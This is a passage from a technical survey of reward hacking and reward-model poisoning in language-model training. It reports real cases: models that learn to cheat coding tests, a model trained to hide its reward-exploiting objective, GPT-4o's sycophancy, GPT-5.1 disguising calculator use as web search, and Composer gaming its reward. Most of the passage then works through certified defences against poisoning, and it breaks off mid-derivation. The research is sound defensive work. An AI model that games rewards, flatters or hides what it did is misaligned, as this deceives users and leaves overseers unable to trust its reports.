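Jose and Stastny then tried to deliver the same message earlier, through about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The resulting model described reward hacking favourably and maintained that view in debates. After reinforcement learning, though, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models trained without the documents. Anyone who had judged the model's attitude from its answers would have expected lower scores. Part of the difference arose before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone raised one of the ten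 measures.

Other tests of changed prompts gave conflicting results. In the UK institute's experiments, a prompt that asked the model to cheat had the highest average misconduct, but Golechha and colleagues agree that the results are too noisy to conclude much. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured only whether the cheating itself persists. Two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the altered prompt and almost never without it. In *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"*, the result depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Llama 3.3 70B still cheated about half the time after a general instruction to cheat was removed, but about zero when the prompt had also described how to cheat. A developer can describe the cheating only if the fault is already known, so such a prompt offers little protection against a poisoned reward that nobody has noticed.

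Anthropic has nevertheless adopted the technique. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the company's risk reports name two models trained this way, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The same paper collects several objections. The technique protects only partly against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and some of its apparent effect may come from training with any fixed prompt, whatever its content. Sentences that resemble the training prompt can also bring the misalignment back, even when they mean the opposite. In that case the behaviour is still in the model and a cue can trigger it, much like a backdoor.

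### Biases that nobody planted

The loopholes in these coding tasks were faults in a test suite, but learned reward models also have faults without any poisoning. *One Bias After Another* measured five high-quality reward models and found biases involving length, flattery, overconfidence, particular models' styles and the order of the answers. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose possible biases and refine them step by step. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours answers with redundant spacing or invented content. A policy trained on these faulty scores may or may not learn the same biases.

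A policy can also learn to exploit reward-model biases in general. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases of reward models and to conceal that it did so. The model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit. Four teams investigated it without knowing its objective. Anthropic later built a public version from Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on material unlike its training data. Because the researchers set out to create this behaviour, the study shows that a model can have it but not how often ordinary training would produce it.

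EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar spread from one exploit to another in coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. After training on some exploits, GPT-OSS models made more use of exploits left out of the training, whether or not the prompt asked them to cheat, while Qwen models did so only when asked. If a developer fixes the fault that a model has learned to exploit, the model may therefore still be more likely to exploit others.

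### A reversed sign in 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early accident at OpenAI. The researchers were training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. A change to their code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever people had rated worst.

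Reversing the whole training signal would usually have produced gibberish, because it also turns the KL penalty into a bonus for moving away from ordinary text. But the bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty as well, which restored its normal effect, so the policy kept writing fluently. Annotators had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, which the reversed reward treated as high ones, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished. They later suggested that any annotator should be able to halt a run, as Toyota's workers can halt an assembly line.

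The formula for $\pi^*$ shows how complete such a reversal can be. In the earlier worked example, the good answer has a reward of 1 and the bad one a reward of 0. Reversing the sign changes these rewards to −1 and 0, so the bad answer leads by 1. It had the same lead when corruption added 2 to its reward, so at $\beta=0.1$ its probability again rises from 0.0005% to 99.96%. Careful annotation makes this kind of fault worse, because accurate ratings identify exactly what people most dislike.

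Reversing the sign of a reward model trained on preference pairs is equivalent to flipping every label. The incident is good evidence that a fluent model will follow a reversed reward to an extreme, but it provides little evidence about the effects of a 1% poisoning rate.

The same project had a second fault, although this time the code worked as intended. After training on 60,000 human comparisons, the summarisation models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for forum posts and 98% for news articles. Annotators preferred one such model's summaries to those written by people in 96% of comparisons for forum posts and 84% for news. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that the researchers had asked annotators only to ensure accuracy, and that copying is an easy way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of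 the forum summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 for the model before training. Ziegler and colleagues add that annotators who mainly look for copying can work faster. A filter for false labels would not have caught this fault, because the labels were honest.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six years later, a faulty reward affected a publicly released model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

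The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The votes probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

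A weighted sum of rewards can go wrong in this way even if no individual signal changes. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer one point below a candid one, users' votes score it two points above, and the reference policy gives both equally often. With all the weight on the primary signal and $\beta=0.1$, the flattering answer has a probability of 0.005%. If the votes get 20% of the weight, the candid answer still leads by 0.4 points, but the flattering answer's probability rises to 1.8%. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points and its probability is 88%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer can't judge a new reward signal without considering how it combines with the others.

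OpenAI released the model after its automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and none of the evaluations that decided the release measured sycophancy. Asking users whether they liked the model was a poor check here, because the suspected cause was training that rewarded the model for being liked.

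It is unclear from OpenAI's account how much the votes contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part". To isolate the effect of the votes, the company would have to train the model again with every change except the votes and compare the two versions, but it reports no such run. Without that comparison, we also don't know at what weight the votes would have become harmless.

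Comparing several platforms doesn't solve this problem. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) observes that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. That optimisation may have caused the chatbots' behaviour, but those platforms may also have had different users or weaker safeguards.

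### Faults traced to rewards in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI traced a later, sillier fault much more precisely. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. Responses to users who had chosen the chatbot's "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as other responses.

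To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the use of creature words rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. OpenAI had also reused some of its models' outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, which could reproduce the pattern in the models trained on them.

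The behaviour continued after OpenAI removed its cause. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool.

This is better causal evidence than the GPT-4o account, because it identifies a particular reward and follows its effect on prompts where the reward did not apply. It still lacks a training run without the suspect reward. The effect spread to other prompts, whereas in the 2023 backdoor experiment behaviour on prompts without the trigger seemed unaffected. An attacker would want to confine the effect in that way to avoid detection, since users and staff noticed the goblins because they appeared in ordinary conversations.

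A more serious fault in GPT-5.1 was that it used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the step as a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that this "calculator hacking" had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the releases it studied, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. A forum user, Jayjader, quotes OpenAI as explaining that a training bug had rewarded superficial use of web tools. According to the same passage, calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release.

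The coding company Cursor trains its Composer model on live user feedback and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two faults in the model's reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, so invalid commands did not lower the reward as failed attempts at a task did. Composer began issuing them on tasks where it was likely to fail, and Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. In the second case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so the model risked no penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of editing. It asked more questions and edited less until Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

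Both faults came from rules about which events counted, not from false labels, and an audit of the feedback data alone could have missed them. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking easier to catch, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done. The short cycle would also help a dynamic adversary, who could see within hours how each batch of false feedback had changed the model.

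Developers have also scored text that they meant to leave out of the reward. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic scored Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning in about 8% of its training episodes.

### Whether anyone has poisoned a production reward model

None of these developers' accounts documents deliberate poisoning of a production reward model. The developers attribute the faults to bugs, badly chosen incentives and honest feedback that favoured the wrong thing. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a developer may not publish an attack, or may not recognise one, since false preferences can look like unusual taste. The published cases include only faults that somebody noticed, so they can't show how common faulty rewards are or what share of them change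 behaviour.

The methods that exposed these accidents would work less well against a careful attacker. Goblins, flattery and calculator hacking all appeared in ordinary use. To catch such faults before release, OpenAI now replays past conversations with a new model and examines its answers. This would have revealed calculator hacking, but the company doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A backdoor whose trigger never appears in those past conversations would not show up.

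## How certificates for a reward model are computed

A developer who can't find the false labels can still limit the damage they do. Some methods prove such a limit by training many reward models and combining their outputs. Others add noise to the labels or to training. Still others leave training unchanged and calculate how much an attacker could have changed its result. The methods differ in all four parts of a certificate: the attack budget, the protected quantity, the assumptions and the bound.

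### Partition and vote

Suppose a developer splits the preference pairs into 20 groups, trains one reward model on each group, and has the 20 models vote on which of two answers, A or B, is better. Each pair trains only one model, so a corrupted pair can change only one vote. If A wins by 14 to 6, it still wins by 11 to 9 after three votes switch to B, but a fourth switch would produce a tie. In general, a lead of at least $2k+1$ votes withstands $k$ corrupted pairs. The lead here is 8, and withstanding three corrupted pairs requires a lead of 7, so the result is certified against three.

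Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced this method for image classifiers. In the example, the budget is three changed examples, the protected quantity is the winner of one comparison, and the bound is that the winner stays the same. The assumptions are easy to break by accident:

- The group must not depend on the label. Datasets often record a preference by listing the winning answer first. If the developer assigns groups by hashing the whole record, a flipped label can move the pair to another group and so change two models. The 14 to 6 result then withstands only one flip.
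- The models must share nothing that the attacker can influence. Levine and Feizi had to correct an earlier training recipe that normalised every model's inputs with statistics from the whole dataset. An attacker who can poison the language model from which all 20 reward models start could likewise corrupt every vote at once.
- Training must be repeatable. The same group of examples must always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sorted the data and fixed the random seeds.

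The certificate does not require clean training data, as Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, which extends the vote to text generated by language models. If the vote is 14 to 6 and at most three examples are corrupt, clean data would have given the same winner. The certificate also covers backdoors, because it applies to the vote on any prompt, including one with a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not work on a model trained on clean data.

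The number of models limits the guarantee. Even a unanimous vote of 20 models withstands only nine changes. Adding models raises this limit but leaves less data to train each one. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten categories. The last column gives the largest attack for which at least half of the test images were both classified correctly and certified.

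| Training method | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 insertions or deletions |
| From scratch | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 insertions or deletions |
| From scratch | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Shared features | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 label flips |
| Shared features | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 label flips |
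| Shared features | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 label flips |

With shared features, the models first learned from all the images without labels, then each learned from the labels in its own group. This works much better because a model that already has good features needs few labels. The method assumes that the attacker can change labels but not images. A reward model built on a pretrained language model also starts with useful features.

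Even so, a vote may not certify enough changes to protect preference data. In Rando and Tramèr's backdoor experiment, 212 false labels among 42,500 reversed the reward model's ranking on prompts with the trigger. Certifying any vote against 212 changes takes at least 425 models, which leaves at most 100 comparisons for each. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. If each model needs 2,000, the same data is enough for only 21 models, and their vote can be certified against at most ten changes, or about 0.02% of the comparisons. A better base model might learn from fewer comparisons, which would raise this limit.

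A better way of combining the models probably won't raise the certificates much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the poisoning that any learning method can withstand. If the conjecture is true, partition and vote comes within a constant factor of that limit when it uses the most data-efficient learner. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) still improves the certificates by reusing each example in several models according to a fixed plan. Another variant, bagging, draws random and possibly overlapping samples for each model and gives probabilistic guarantees.

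A developer can also define the budget as a number of annotators instead of a number of labels. If each annotator's comparisons all go into the same group, three malicious annotators can change at most three votes, however many labels they falsify. This would suit a crowd-work site where accounts are expensive to obtain, but it gives little protection if fake accounts are cheap.

### The median of many scores

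A vote identifies the better answer, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each one. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, replace the vote with a median. Suppose 21 reward models, trained on separate groups of data, score an answer. The median is the 11th score in order. If an attacker corrupts three models, the worst upward attack replaces three low scores with very high ones, which moves the median to the original 14th score. The reverse attack moves it to the original 8th, so the median stays between these two scores whatever the corrupted models do. The mean has no such limits, because one corrupted model that raises its score by 1,000 points raises the mean by about 48.

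The budget is again three changed examples, with the same assumptions about separate training. The certificate bounds the median score within an interval. This bound holds for every answer at once because an attacker who corrupts three models corrupts the same three on every prompt. At least 18 reliable scores therefore remain for any answer, including one that the policy has not yet produced. If at most three models are corrupt, a developer can also infer that the clean median lies between the 8th and 14th of the observed scores.

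The width of the interval depends on how much the models disagree. On an answer like those in the training data, the 8th and 14th scores might be 1.9 and 2.1. On an unfamiliar answer, models that learned from different comparisons may extrapolate differently, and the same two scores might be −1 and 3. The second interval is equally correct but much less informative. Reinforcement learning tends to move the policy towards unfamiliar answers, so the average width on the original preference data would underestimate the width on the answers the policy produces.

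Reward models trained on preference pairs need one further step because their loss depends only on score differences within a prompt. Each of the 21 models may therefore have a different zero point, which could make the median of their raw scores meaningless. To fix this, the developer can choose a reference answer for each prompt and subtract each model's score for that answer from its other scores. Each model's adjustment uses only its own scores, so a corrupted example still affects only one model.

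The basic rule assumes that a single changed example can make a model give any score. Hammoudeh and Lowd obtain larger certificates by proving that some models need more than one changed example. If each of the 14 models with the lowest scores needed at least two changes to exceed the upper limit, the budget for that limit would rise from three to seven. In their tests on regression and classification datasets, they could guarantee the accuracy of up to half of the predictions with 1% of the training set corrupted. Under the basic rule, certifying predictions against 1% corruption means each model must learn from fewer than 50 examples, and reward models have so far needed far more.

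The extra computation comes mainly after training. Training 21 models, each on a twenty-first of the data, takes about as much computation as training one model on all of it, but all 21 models must then score every answer. Sharing a frozen base model and training only a small final layer for each group would reduce the computation, but it would also limit what each model can learn.

### Noise on the labels

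A developer can also randomise the labels instead of dividing them. In randomised smoothing, the developer flips each training label with probability $q$ and trains a model on the result. The final prediction is the one that models would give most often if this were repeated for every possible pattern of flips. An attacker who flips a few labels changes this prediction only if those flips can be distinguished from the many random ones.

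Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, turn this into a certificate. If a share $p$ of the models, weighted by how likely each pattern of flips is, agrees on a prediction, no attacker can change it by flipping $r$ labels as long as

$$r \le \frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

The certificate guarantees that the predicted label for one input stays the same if an attacker flips at most $r$ labels and changes nothing else.

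With 10% noise, 99% agreement is not enough to certify against one flip. With 40% noise, the same agreement certifies against 19 flips, but models trained on such noisy labels are much less likely to agree. To certify against 100 flips at 10% noise, the share of models that disagree must be below about 1 in $10^{153}$, which nobody could establish by training a sample of models.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can directly calculate a limit on the probability of disagreement. This makes the certificate deterministic and fast, with computing time that grows in proportion to the number of training examples. However, the method works only for a linear layer on fixed features, which the developer must not have learned from the poisoned labels. A separate, slower calculation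 certifies about twice as many flips for the same level of agreement.

The largest datasets in their tests had 60,000 examples. On 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, they could change more than 99% of an ordinary model's test predictions by flipping at most 23 labels per prediction. The smoothed classifier's predictions were both correct and certified against 23 flips for 81.3% of the test pictures. On CIFAR-10, its predictions for half of the test images were correct and certified against 175 flips, compared with 392 for Levine and Feizi's method. The test closest to preference data used 25,000 film reviews, and the classifier's ordinary accuracy was about 79%.

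A linear reward model could use this certificate. The input would be the difference between two answers' features, and the label would indicate which answer people preferred. The certificate would then cover the ranking of that pair but would give no interval for either answer's score.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to prevent a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in the training set. It does this by limiting the influence of each example, which also limits a poisoner. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set of outcomes $S$,

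$$P\big(M(D)\in S\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(M(D')\in S\big)$$

Changing $k$ examples one after another multiplies the probability by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Suppose training on clean data has a 0.1% probability of producing a reward model that favours some harmful answer. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, an attacker who changes 20 examples can raise that probability to at most 0.74%. With $\varepsilon=1$, the factor is 485 million, so the guarantee places no limit on the probability.

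The budget is therefore $k$ changed examples, and the bound limits the factor by which they can multiply the probability that the trained reward model has property $S$. The protected quantity is unusually broad because $S$ can be any property of the model. The guarantee assumes that the attacker can't predict the random noise added during training. It also allows a small chance of a bad outcome, whereas a vote certificate rules out a change altogether.

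The usual way to train a neural network privately is to cap each example's gradient and add random noise to every update. This works with large models and requires training only one, but the noise lowers accuracy, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise. Bose and colleagues cite earlier work showing that privacy can give statistical guarantees in some limited poisoning settings.

### Bounds carried through training

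A developer may prefer to keep the ordinary training procedure and ask how far poisoning could have changed its result. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, do this by tracking an interval for each of the model's parameters. At first, each interval contains only the parameter's starting value. For every batch of training data, they then take three steps:

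1. They bound the gradient that each honest example could produce for any parameters within the current intervals.
2. They replace up to $n$ of these gradients with the worst ones that the attacker could cause.
3. They widen the parameter intervals to include every update that could result.

If an attacker can corrupt up to $n$ examples in each batch, the developer can compute an interval for each of the reward model's parameters. At the end of training, these intervals contain every model that such an attack could have produced, so the developer can bound the output for any input. The proof assumes that the developer fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the developer must also cap the gradients.

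Suppose a model has one parameter, a batch contains 100 examples, the learning rate is 0.1, and the developer limits each gradient to between −1 and 1. An attacker who controls five examples can shift the average gradient by at most 0.1 and the parameter by at most 0.01 in the first step. Later steps are harder to bound because the gradients from clean examples also depend on the parameter, which may already have shifted.

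The intervals can become far too wide. For example, if a rule moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards each new data point, an old error shrinks by 10% at each step. But the interval for that error grows by 10%, because the method pairs the highest possible estimate with the gradient for the lowest. After 100 steps, the error is 0.003% of its original size, while the interval is nearly 14,000 times its original width. Sosnin and colleagues accordingly report that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. Larger models also have looser guarantees.

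Label flips are especially difficult to certify against. In a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons, allowing five flipped labels per batch gave bounds about as wide as allowing small changes to the features of 200 examples. When Sosnin and colleagues compared methods on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, their method never beat partition and vote, and it beat randomised smoothing only for small numbers of flips. Its advantage is that it needs less computation. It typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training and produces one model, whereas partition and vote used 3,000 in that comparison.

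The method did better when fine-tuning only the last layer of a pretrained model. In a test on retinal scans, each batch contained 3,000 scans showing a condition absent from the earlier training. An attacker would have had to mislabel about 600 of them before the guaranteed accuracy fell to the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. A small reward layer on a frozen language model is a similar setup, but the method would still need to be tested on it.

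*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends this approach to differential privacy and to unlearning, which means removing an example's influence from a trained model. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes the looseness by writing the attack, the training and the test as one optimisation problem whose solution is the worst possible attack. Its experiments cover only small models.

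### An attacker who reacts during training

Partition and vote can withstand an attacker who watches training, provided that the honest data stays the same. Whenever and however the attacker chooses the three false examples, they affect at most three models. The guarantee fails if developers collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, because one false label can then change the policy, which changes the answers that honest people compare, and those comparisons enter every group.

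The interval method also allows for an attacker who reacts, because its budget lets the attacker choose the worst examples in each batch for any parameters training has reached so far. Sosnin and colleagues explicitly include adaptive changes, although Bose and colleagues classify the method among those for attackers who don't react. Bose and colleagues add a bound for training that continues indefinitely, during which the interval method's bounds would keep growing.

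Training can be modelled as an update $\theta_{t+1}=F(\theta_t,z_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the current parameters and $z_t$ is the next data point. With a fixed probability $\alpha$, the attacker chooses $z_t$ from a permitted set; otherwise, $z_t$ comes from honest data. The next parameters depend only on the current ones and the new data point, so training is a Markov process. The attacker tries to maximise the long-run average of a loss $\ell(\theta)$, such as the model's error on some target data.

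Finding the best attack looks hopeless, because the attacker can react to every possible state of the model. The calculation becomes simpler in terms of how often each situation occurs. Let $d(\theta,z)$ be the long-run frequency with which the parameters are $\theta$ and the attacker's choice is $z$. The worst attack solves

$$\max_{d}\; \mathbb{E}_{(\theta,z)\sim d}\big[\ell(\theta)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(\theta,z)\sim d}\big[\Pi(\theta'\,|\,\theta,z)\big]=d(\theta')\;\text{ for every }\theta'$$

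where $\Pi(\theta'\,|\,\theta,z)$ is the probability that the next update produces $\theta'$, and $d(\theta')$ is how often the parameters equal $\theta'$. The constraint requires these frequencies to be the same before and after an update. This is a linear programme, because both the objective and the constraint are linear in $d$. It has infinitely many unknowns, so nobody can solve it directly.

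The dual problem gives an upper bound without solving the original. Choose any function $\lambda$ that assigns a number to each set of parameters, and calculate

$$c = \sup_{\theta,\,z}\Big\{\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(\theta')\,|\,\theta,z\big] - \lambda(\theta)\Big\}$$

No dynamic attack can make the average loss exceed $c$. By definition, the loss at each step is at most $c$ plus the expected fall in $\lambda$. Over many steps these falls add up to the difference between the first and last values of $\lambda$, as the added rewards do in potential shaping. Dividing by the number of steps makes that difference negligible if $\lambda$ stays bounded. The bound is valid for any bounded $\lambda$, though a bad choice makes it loose.

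Suppose, as an example, that a learner is estimating an average whose true value is 0. Honest data points have a standard deviation of 1, and each update moves the estimate 1% of the way towards the next point. The attacker supplies 5% of the points and can choose any value from −10 to 10. With $\lambda(\theta)=92\,\theta^2$, the formula certifies an average squared error of at most 0.304. An attacker who always submits 10, without watching training, already causes an error of 0.279, so watching training can raise the damage by at most 9%. The advantage is small because one extreme value is nearly the best choice throughout training. This was not true of the table-based learner that Zhang and colleagues attacked, where the best false reward changed as training progressed.

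### Choosing settings that limit the damage

Bose and colleagues use the certificate to choose a learning algorithm's settings. They minimise

$$\text{loss without an attack} + \kappa\times\text{certified loss under attack}$$

where a larger $\kappa$ puts more weight on safety. An online learner doesn't have its future data in advance, so they average this sum over related tasks. To choose settings for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, for example, they used other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9.

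When estimating an average, the defence adds random noise to each update. The paper reports that noise with a suitable shape greatly reduced the error under attack in simulations with 20-dimensional data. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's own model, in which the update is linear and the loss is squared error. Under those conditions, independent noise adds its own variance and removes none of the shift that a steady attacker causes. It therefore can't lower the worst-case error in this problem, even if it lowered the error against the simulated attacker.

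For linear classifiers, the defence is regularisation, which pulls the parameters towards zero at each step. With a regularisation strength of $\sigma$ and inputs of length at most 1, the parameter vector is never longer than $1/\sigma$, even under attack. Strong regularisation limits the damage but also brings the model's scores closer together when there is no attack. The bound applies to hinge loss, which is $\max(0,\,1-y\,\theta^{\top}x)$ for an input $x$ with label $y$. A model that gives every input a score of zero has a hinge loss of 1, so a certified loss above 1 does not rule out a model worse than one that has learned nothing.

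Bose and colleagues tested these certificates on image tasks with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. The measured loss under three kinds of simulated attack was always below the certified upper bound, as a valid certificate requires. The gap between the measured loss and the bound could be due to a loose bound, weak attacks or both.

### The reward-learning experiment

In the same paper, Bose and colleagues applied the method to HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated language models' answers on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They passed each prompt and answer through BERT, an older language model, and reduced the resulting features to 30 dimensions. The reward model was linear, with a score of $\theta^{\top}x$. They rescaled the ratings from 0–4 to between −1 and 1 and trained the model with regularised hinge loss.

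Bose and colleagues calculated certificates for helpfulness and correctness under different settings for learning rate and regularisation. Poorly chosen settings gave a higher certified loss than those chosen with the certificate, and left the model more vulnerable to simulated attacks. The researchers did not train a policy on any of the reward models, so the experiment does not measure how poisoning would affect an AI system's answers.

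The reward model also differs from those used in RLHF because it learns from ratings of single answers, not from preference pairs. Hinge loss is an odd choice for ratings with five levels. An answer rated 4 has a label of 1 and reaches zero loss at a score of 1. An answer rated 3 has a label of 0.5 and needs a score of 2, so training pushes the worse answer towards the higher score. An answer rated 2 has a label of 0, so its score doesn't affect the loss. A low certified loss would show that the model still separates good answers from bad ones on average, but not that it ranks good answers correctly.

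In this certificate, the budget is the probability $\alpha$ that each data point comes from the attacker, and the protected quantity is the long-run average loss. This average can hide damage concentrated in one topic or in part of the time. If an attacker raised the loss by 5 points on a topic that made up 1% of the target data, the average would rise by only 0.05. Similarly, a bound of 0.5 permits a loss of 5 for a tenth of the time. A developer typically trains a policy against one version of the reward model, and that version could come from the period of high loss.

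The certificate also assumes that honest data always comes from the same distribution. In RLHF with repeated rounds of feedback, people compare answers from a policy that earlier labels have changed. For the bound to cover the whole loop, the model of training would have to include the effect of earlier labels on later data.

The method is also hard to scale. Bose and colleagues choose $\lambda$ from the quadratic functions, which have about 500 coefficients for the HelpSteer model but would have about $5\times10^{17}$ for a reward model with a billion parameters. They name deep learning with human feedback as future work and suggest that AI systems might help to find better bounds. *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, published by the software company ServiceNow, where one of them works, goes further and proposes that the framework can protect reward models in reinforcement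 learning. The HelpSteer experiment tested only the first stage of that proposal.

Yang and colleagues' October 2026 defence for DPO, which discards the $K$ comparisons whose flips could shift the gradient most, is a related later certificate, but it covers an attacker who flips up to $K$ labels before training begins. If there are $N$ comparisons and $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$ are the possible shifts, their explicit limit on the error in the gradient is

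$$\frac{K s_{K+1}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_j}{N}+\frac{K s_{K+1}}{N-K}$$

Without any defence, the error is at most $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_j$. This is already one of the terms above, and discarding honest comparisons also moves training away from the clean result, so the explicit guarantee is never better than the one for ordinary DPO. In the experiments, discarding comparisons helped most when the attacker had flipped the ones with the largest possible shifts.

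## When a guarantee on the reward becomes a guarantee on the policy

A certificate for a reward model limits how far an attacker can move its scores. Developers care about the policy trained on those scores, and how much a certificate guarantees about the policy depends on what it guarantees about the scores. It may guarantee that the scores used in training did not change at all, that no score moved by more than a fixed amount, or only that the scores are accurate on average.

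### Unchanged scores

Suppose a developer compares each of the policy's answers with a fixed reference answer. Twenty reward models trained with partition and vote then vote on which is better, and the policy's answer earns a reward of 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. If at most three preference pairs are corrupt, a lead of at least 7 votes certifies the result. If every vote in the training run has such a lead, the poisoning has no effect on the policy.

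The proof follows training step by step. The clean run and the poisoned run start from the same policy and use the same prompts and random numbers, so they produce the same answers in the first step. The votes on those answers are certified, so the rewards are the same. The same rewards give the same update, so both runs enter the second step with the same policy. The same argument applies to each later step, so both runs end with the same policy.

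A guarantee on the policy is the strongest conclusion available, because it covers the policy's answers to every prompt, including ones nobody tested. The developer needs certificates only for answers that came up in training. Partition and vote normally fails over repeated rounds of feedback, but this guarantee helps there because a policy that provably hasn't changed gives honest people the same answers to compare. The argument requires a starting policy free of the attacker's influence, so it doesn't cover attacks that also poison fine-tuning.

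A single uncertified score invalidates the argument. It can change the average reward for its prompt, and therefore the advantage of every answer in the group. The resulting update changes weights that all prompts share, so the two runs may produce different answers from then on. The developer's certificates cover only the answers in the run that took place, not those the clean run would have produced. Every update from the step with the uncertified score onward is therefore uncertain.

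Long runs make such a failure likely. A run with 10,000 prompts and eight answers per prompt uses 80,000 scores. If each score independently has a 99.99% chance of being certified, about eight will fail, and the chance that none fails is 0.03%. Dropping the uncertified answers doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can influence which ones the developer drops. For example, a vote of 14 to 6 has a lead of 8 and passes. If poisoning flips one model's vote, the lead falls to 6 and the vote fails, so the clean run would keep an answer that the poisoned run drops.

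Scores with decimals are harder still, because the median of many reward models usually shifts slightly when one model changes. Rounding can help, since a certified interval from 1.9 to 2.1 always rounds to 2, but one from 2.4 to 2.6 could round to 2 or 3. If intervals are 0.2 wide and fall at random, about a fifth of them could round to either of two numbers. Fixing the randomness also takes care, because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can change the sum slightly and eventually change which word the policy samples.

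### Scores that all stay close

Most certificates allow scores to move a little. Let $r$ be the reward that clean data would have produced and $\hat r$ the poisoned one, and suppose they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every answer to every prompt. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the policy's average reward under $r$ minus the KL penalty. The penalty is the same for both rewards, so $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for any policy. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for $r$ and $\hat\pi$ the best for $\hat r$, then

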